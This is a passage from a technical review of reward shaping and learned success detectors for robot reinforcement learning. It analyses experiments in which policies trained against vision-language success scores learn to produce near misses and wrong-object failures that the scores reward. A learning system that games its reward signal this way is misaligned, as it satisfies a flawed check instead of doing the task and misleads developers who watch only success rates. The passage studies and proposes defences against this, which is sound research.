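The shared estimate creates a problem at the end of an episode. If the model wrongly lowers its estimate from 20 steps to 1, the robot earns a reward of 19. If the episode continued, a corrected estimate would cancel that reward, but the same error makes the program end the episode, so the robot keeps it.

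Real robots pushing blocks around a table succeeded about 62 per cent of the time after imitation and about 87 per cent after some 20 hours of practice. One person looked after three or four robots and only reset the scene. The robots then practised pushing a banana, which was not in the training data, and success rose from about 63 to 85 per cent in eight hours. These trials show that a shared estimate can support useful learning. They did not include a comparison with an independent success signal, and it is unclear from the description whether people or the model's own detector scored the real attempts.

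In a simulated insertion task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of its socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small reward whenever the simulator confirmed success. They built a real copy of the task but did not complete the training experiment on it. They also found that success could peak and then fall as training continued, and suggest that the policy was over-optimising the reward.

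### People as success detectors

Human success labels can be enough to train a robot that already succeeds occasionally. In *RoboReward* (2026), the only reward was a 1 that a human labeller gave for each success. The success rate rose from 5 to 75 per cent on moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 90 per cent on opening a drawer, with 20 test attempts for each. Training on a learned model's ratings of whole attempts closed much but not all of the gap to human labels.

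Nie and colleagues combined human success labels with potential-based shaping. Their progress model learns partly from mishaps. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model learns to give a lower score after the drop than before it or after the recovery. This doesn't require anyone to estimate what percentage of the task the drop undid.

The trials used Franka robot arms on six tasks. Three were insertion tasks (a plug, a memory module and a network cable), and the others were stacking bowls, pressing buttons and putting vegetables on a plate. In every condition, a person decided whether the robot had succeeded. The progress models stayed frozen, and the potential was 0 in terminal states. Each reward had three 30-minute training runs per task, with 20 test attempts after each run. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

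| Reward | Insertion tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| Success plus RoboMeter as a potential | 37.8 | 81.7 |
| Success plus Event2Reward as a potential | 60.0 | 90.0 |

On average, Robo-Dopamine's model did no better than RoboMeter in either group. It had adapted to one demonstration per task, while the other two models used five successful and five flawed attempts.

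This is better evidence for learned potentials than Robo-Dopamine's own trials, because the progress model had no control over the success signal and the learner was the same for every reward. But Nie and colleagues did not test the same estimates as raw scores or plain changes, so the experiment shows that these potentials helped, but not that the potential-based form was necessary. RARM and the method of Tsao and colleagues also outperformed success-only training on real robots, and neither uses that form.

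### Small samples, human help and short training

Tan and colleagues give test counts for three of their real tasks, with 19, 20 and 19 successes in 20 attempts each. Nineteen successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 75 to 99.9 per cent. When they changed the scene layout, success at inserting a square block fell from 19 to 15 out of 20. If the new layout made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

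More test attempts can't make up for too few training runs, because all the attempts by one policy are affected by how its training happened to go. On one simulated task in Nie and colleagues' experiments, five training runs with the sparse reward ended at an average success rate of 39.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 48.2 points, so some runs nearly mastered the task while others learned almost nothing. Three runs on a real robot could easily miss one of these outcomes. The gap of 36.7 points on the insertion tasks is more convincing because it averages nine runs for each reward.

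Human help makes it harder to tell what the reward contributed. In Robo-Dopamine, a correction can show the robot how to finish, and the imitation part of the algorithm learns from that correction regardless of what the progress model predicts. Corrections may also steer the robot away from a false finish before it learns to repeat it. Liang and colleagues point out more generally that a policy's performance depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together.

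Nie and colleagues gave the robot less help during practice. Each insertion run began with 20 demonstrations and 10 human-assisted attempts, and then the robot practised alone. An operator could stop dangerous movements but did not correct them. The person who judged success may still have known which reward was in use, since the paper doesn't describe any blinding.

Short training runs measure learning speed better than final ability. In an extra experiment with one run per reward, the robot first inserted the plug ten times in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after about 45 minutes with the sparse reward. A test at 30 minutes would have heavily favoured shaping, although both runs reached the same standard soon afterwards. This result fits policy invariance, but one run per reward is weak evidence for it.

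A short run also gives the robot little time to discover errors in a learned success detector. If the robot triggers a false success by chance once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 14 per cent chance of doing so in a run of 150 attempts. A robot that practises for weeks would almost certainly find the error, and could then learn to repeat it.

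## Tests of whether the success signal can be trusted

Because potential-based shaping preserves the success detector's mistakes, the detector needs tests of its own.

### A detector that accepts near misses

Suppose a detector accepts every real insertion and 80 per cent of near misses, such as a peg lying across the hole, and rejects all other failures. Policy A inserts the peg in 60 per cent of its attempts and never produces a near miss. Policy B inserts it in 30 per cent and produces a near miss in another 50 per cent. Without discounting, their average rewards are

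A: 0.60

B: 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.70.

The detector ranks B above the other policy, although B succeeds half as often. If the designer adds a progress estimate that starts at 0.2 as a potential, both policies' returns fall by 0.2 under the invariance theorem, to 0.50 for B and 0.40 for the other policy. B still leads by 0.10, and even a perfect progress model would leave that gap unchanged.

A test can easily miss the detector's errors. The detector is always right about policy A's attempts but wrong about 40 per cent of policy B's. A developer who checks it only on recordings from a policy like A will find no errors, and training can then move the robot's policy towards B.

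Errors that fall evenly on all failures do less harm. If a detector accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures of every kind, a policy that succeeds with probability p earns

f + p(t − f)

on average. This rises with p as long as t exceeds f, so the ranking by success rate survives, although the gaps shrink and learning gets noisier. The order can reverse only when the detector favours a kind of failure that some policies produce more than others.

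When the detector checks every step, the chance of at least one false success grows with the number of steps. If each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false success, a failing robot has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 steps. Missed successes are less serious if the detector can check again, since a 30 per cent chance of missing a success falls to 2.7 per cent after three independent checks.

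*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested the effect of detector errors in systems where one model gives a robot commands and moves on to the next when a detector reports success. Corrupting 10 per cent of the detector's answers did not hurt performance. At higher rates, false successes hurt it badly and missed successes only moderately. However, the injected errors were independent, and a real detector may miss the same success repeatedly.

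### How often learned detectors are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models as success detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The paper measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 0.50.

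The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on contact, such as a part being fully seated. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success. All five detectors built for robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Suppose a detector accepts 77 per cent of successes and rejects 77 per cent of failures, and the robot succeeds in 5 of its first 100 attempts. The detector will accept about 4 successes and 22 failures, so about 85 per cent of the success rewards will go to failures. By the formula above, the robot could still learn the task if those 22 were a random selection of failures. But if most of them show the peg lying across the hole, the robot will probably learn to lay it there.

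A method that scores well on a single collection of recordings can do poorly in another test. *TOPReward* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.939 for its method with an eight-billion-parameter model on 279 attempts, meaning that a randomly chosen success ranked above a randomly chosen failure about 94 per cent of the time. When Liang and colleagues used the method with a model of that size to pick the most complete of several attempts at a task, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. They used a simpler version of the method's score, which may partly explain the weaker result.

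### Training against a learned success score

The tests above all use recorded attempts. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies against frozen visual success scores and used the simulator's exact state to see what the policies had learned.

In the main task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. At the end of each attempt, RoboMeter received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success was the only reward. The control runs instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Every run started from the same policy, trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts, and was tested on the same 512 scenes.

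Before training, the policy's success rate was 17.2 per cent and its wrong-object failure rate was 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMeter's success score | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| RoboMeter's progress score, with success ending the episode | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
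| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Both kinds of learned score raised the success rate, but wrong-object failures rose by at least as much. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen only the improvement. Over five runs each, training with RoboMeter's success score produced 9.2 ± 3.8 points more of these failures than training on completion. With three more runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 ± 3.3 points.

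The same eight pairs of runs include a real example of policies A and B. The policies trained on completion succeeded 4.5 ± 3.3 points more often, but their average RoboMeter score was 0.056 ± 0.032 lower. Potential-based shaping, which Luo and colleagues didn't use, would have preserved this wrong ranking.

The third row of the table follows the method that *Robometer* (2026) recommends for reinforcement learning. The robot receives a penalty at each step, earns RoboMeter's progress score, and finishes when the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of 4,464 attempts at the drawer task, that threshold accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures, 73 per cent of successes and under 2 per cent of other failures. The robot also reached the threshold earlier on average with the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 compared with step 295 for the correct one, and so received fewer penalties.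 Robo-Dopamine's 0.95 threshold similarly turns a learned score into a success reward, though Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

The effect carried over to a real Franka arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
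| Trained on RoboMeter's success score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Their success rates were too close to distinguish. The robot trials show that the learned behaviour transfers, but they don't show what would happen if the robot were trained on real images.

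### Why the score passed the usual check

RoboMeter distinguished successes from failures well overall. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than chance. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, and the other 352 were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average

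(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in wrong-object failures with a standard model of training that maximises reward while staying close to the starting policy. Each attempt τ becomes more or less likely according to its score r:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(τ)/β),

where a large β means weak training. At first, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were therefore well above average, and both grew at the expense of attempts that achieved little. This doesn't require the detector to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one.

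With stronger training, the highest scores matter most. In one experiment, the learner could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered an otherwise frozen policy. After one run with RoboMeter's score as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same training with task completion as the reward produced 54 successes.

Luo and colleagues used a stacking task to test whether the explanation could predict failures in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, and RoboMeter gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted failure only when a nearly red decoy occupied that position and the robot trained with that decoy alone. In that arrangement, training on RoboMeter's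 reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, RoboMeter's reward also eliminated them, and success reached 88 and 84 per cent.

This explanation leads to a check that developers can run before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of each suspicious type of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, with seven of the predictions made before training, and it needed only 120 to 512 labelled attempts. But developers have to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally.

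### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues reduced the false reward by changing the images. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position, renders the eight frames again and gives them to RoboMeter. The robot and the middle drawer stay where the attempt left them. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if it had opened nothing, and the average score for wrong-object failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19.

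Training on these scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, about the same as training on completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the policies' wrong-object failure rate was 13.3 ± 10.0 points lower than that of policies trained on RoboMeter's original scores. Re-rendering the final scene without moving anything didn't help.

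A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, but it failed on the drawer task. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer that far, and training under this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

Labelled failures are another remedy when no simulator can reset the scene. In a second version of the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator and used its output as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 ± 3.6 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by RoboMeter's score did not improve results further.

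### Scores that follow the clock

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies. They found that the evaluators' scores follow the course of an execution more closely than the state of the task. The evaluators included specialised reward models and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, so the reference score falls if, for example, a robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled.

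No evaluator detected lost progress reliably. The reference progress changed at 17,381 of the one-second steps and fell at 1,702 of them. VLAC-Cut, the specialised single-camera model with the best balance of hits and false alarms, caught 27 per cent of the falls, and 28 per cent of the falls it predicted were real. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored whole videos, 74 per cent of the falls it predicted were real, but it caught only 24 per cent of all real falls. On a measure that weights rises and falls equally, half of the 18 specialised single-camera models did worse than a rule that always predicts a rise.

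For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state in most of the 131 executions where the task suffered a setback or ended unfinished. A control that ignored the images and reported only the elapsed time got a perfect result on the usual test, which checks whether scores rise over a successful video.

A potential that depends only on time has no effect on which action is best. Let Φ = t/T at step t of an episode with a limit of T steps. The shaping reward for any action that doesn't end the episode is

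γ(t + 1)/T − t/T.

The action doesn't appear in this formula. At step 50 of 100, with γ = 0.99, the robot gets 0.99 × 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.0049 whether it moves the peg closer, waits or drops it. If an action ends the episode, the robot immediately gets −0.50 because the final potential is 0, but if it continues, its remaining shaping rewards also add up to −0.50. The potential therefore gives the robot no guidance, though it does no harm if the critic receives the time step as an input.

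The same score would be useless as a success detector. With a threshold of 0.95, it would mark every episode as a success at step 95, whatever the robot had done. A score that responds weakly to setbacks causes a similar problem. If a robot pulls out an inserted peg and the score stays high, a potential based on that score only fails to penalize the removal, but a detector based on it wrongly reports success.

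Final scores were more trustworthy than scores during the task. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the most complete attempt in 85 per cent of the 28 tasks where attempts ended at different stages. Liang and colleagues also examined 34 failures in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect or broke a condition of the task, for example by using the wrong basket. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6 per cent of these failures at least as high as a typical success, compared with 9 per cent for RoboMeter and 56 per cent for an early Robo-Dopamine model running with one camera and a blank goal image.

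RoboMeter's 9 per cent amounts to only three videos, and none of those robots had trained against its score. This low rate is compatible with the rise in wrong-object failures that Luo and colleagues found, because training against a detector's score makes failures more common if the detector scores them highly.

Training labels based on time contribute to this problem. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead marks real mistakes, such as dropped objects, in a dataset of 3,156 robot episodes, and lowers the progress label during each one. A rule still sets how fast the label falls, and it can't fall faster than it was rising before the mistake, so a sudden loss appears gradual. Every episode also ends in success, which limits what a success detector could learn from the dataset.

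### Where the success signal can come from

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They compare the resources needed for each verdict, how early it arrives and how often a system can obtain one, and conclude that every method requires some resources. If a robot also uses a progress model, it matters whether the success detector is likely to make the same mistakes.

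| Source | Typical error | Cost | Independence from the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | A badly written success rule | Very low per attempt, but only in simulation | Complete |
| Sensor at the goal | A fault, or a trigger by the wrong object | Equipment and set-up for each task | High |
| Person | Slips and ambiguous cases | Attention for every attempt | High, if the person can't see the model's score |
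| Separate learned classifier | Failures that look like success | Low per attempt after training | Partial |
| The progress model itself | Any overestimate that crosses the threshold | Almost nothing extra | None |

The success detector's independence from the progress model matters because that model guides the robot's search, so the robot will often try positions that the model overrates. A separate detector can reject these positions, and the critic then gradually learns to offset the misleading potential. Robo-Dopamine uses the same model to judge both progress and success, so it lacks this correction.

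A second vision model is only a partly independent check, because its errors can overlap with those of the first. Navasardyan and colleagues' two best detectors were each wrong on about a quarter of the attempts. Both were wrong on 27 per cent of the attempts that at least one misjudged, compared with the roughly 14 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. A majority vote of the best three detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

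Vision models often lack the same evidence, because a camera viewing the whole table may show the decisive contact in only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best detector's score by about two points. In Liang and colleagues' tests, extra cameras helped models that had separate inputs for them, but no evaluator could report that a view was insufficient. A force sensor would add a different kind of evidence, but the detectors in the FailBench test didn't use the force or sound recordings that four of its sources include.

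The robot's own sensors can also be wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tests whether joint measurements or camera images can later reveal which simulated attempts failed despite passing the robot's automatic success check. It warns that the signal in the joint measurements is fragile.

People can judge unfamiliar failures, but labelling all 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs would take a lot of work. It takes less work to let a classifier label every attempt and have a person check a random sample of the ones it accepts. If a fifth of the accepted attempts are really failures, 30 checks have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding none. The person should repeat the check during training, since the policy's failures change as it learns.

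### Damage that the task definition leaves out

A perfectly accurate detector can still reward bad behaviour if the task definition leaves something out. For example, if the definition mentions only inserting a peg, the detector is correct to accept an attempt in which the robot inserts the peg but breaks a cup on the way.

Suppose one policy always inserts the peg at step 50 but breaks the cup, and a second goes around the cup and inserts the peg at step 60. With γ = 0.99, their sparse returns are about 0.61 and 0.55, so the first policy ranks higher. A progress model might give lower scores after the cup breaks, but using those scores as a potential can't change the ranking. The designer has to penalize the damage in R. A penalty of 0.1 when the cup breaks at step 30 would reduce the first policy's return to about 0.54, just below the second's.

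*RoboPRO* (2026) showed that success rates can miss side effects. When clutter was added to the scenes, the rate of collisions with objects rose from 0.03 to between 0.27 and 0.37 for three robot policies, while their success rates fell by only 0.09 to 0.13. Luo and colleagues' re-rendering would remove such side effects from the images the reward model scores, because it puts every unnamed object back first. In the drawer task, policies trained on scores from re-rendered images disturbed the upper drawer in about as many attempts as policies trained on completion.

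Learned reward models don't reliably judge robot attempts the way people do. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models, including Robo-Dopamine's, with people's rankings of real robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of comparisons for picking and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. In another example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the instruction had told it not to touch. All three models wrongly gave high scores. If the instruction had said only to move the lid, the fault would have been in the instruction, for not ruling out the collision.

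*OopsieVerse* (2026) adds damage to the simulator's record by tracking a "health" value for each object, based on contact forces, temperature and spilled liquid, across 32 household tasks. A designer can subtract lost health from the task reward and still add a progress estimate as a potential. On a real robot, someone has to decide which kinds of damage count and find a way to detect them.
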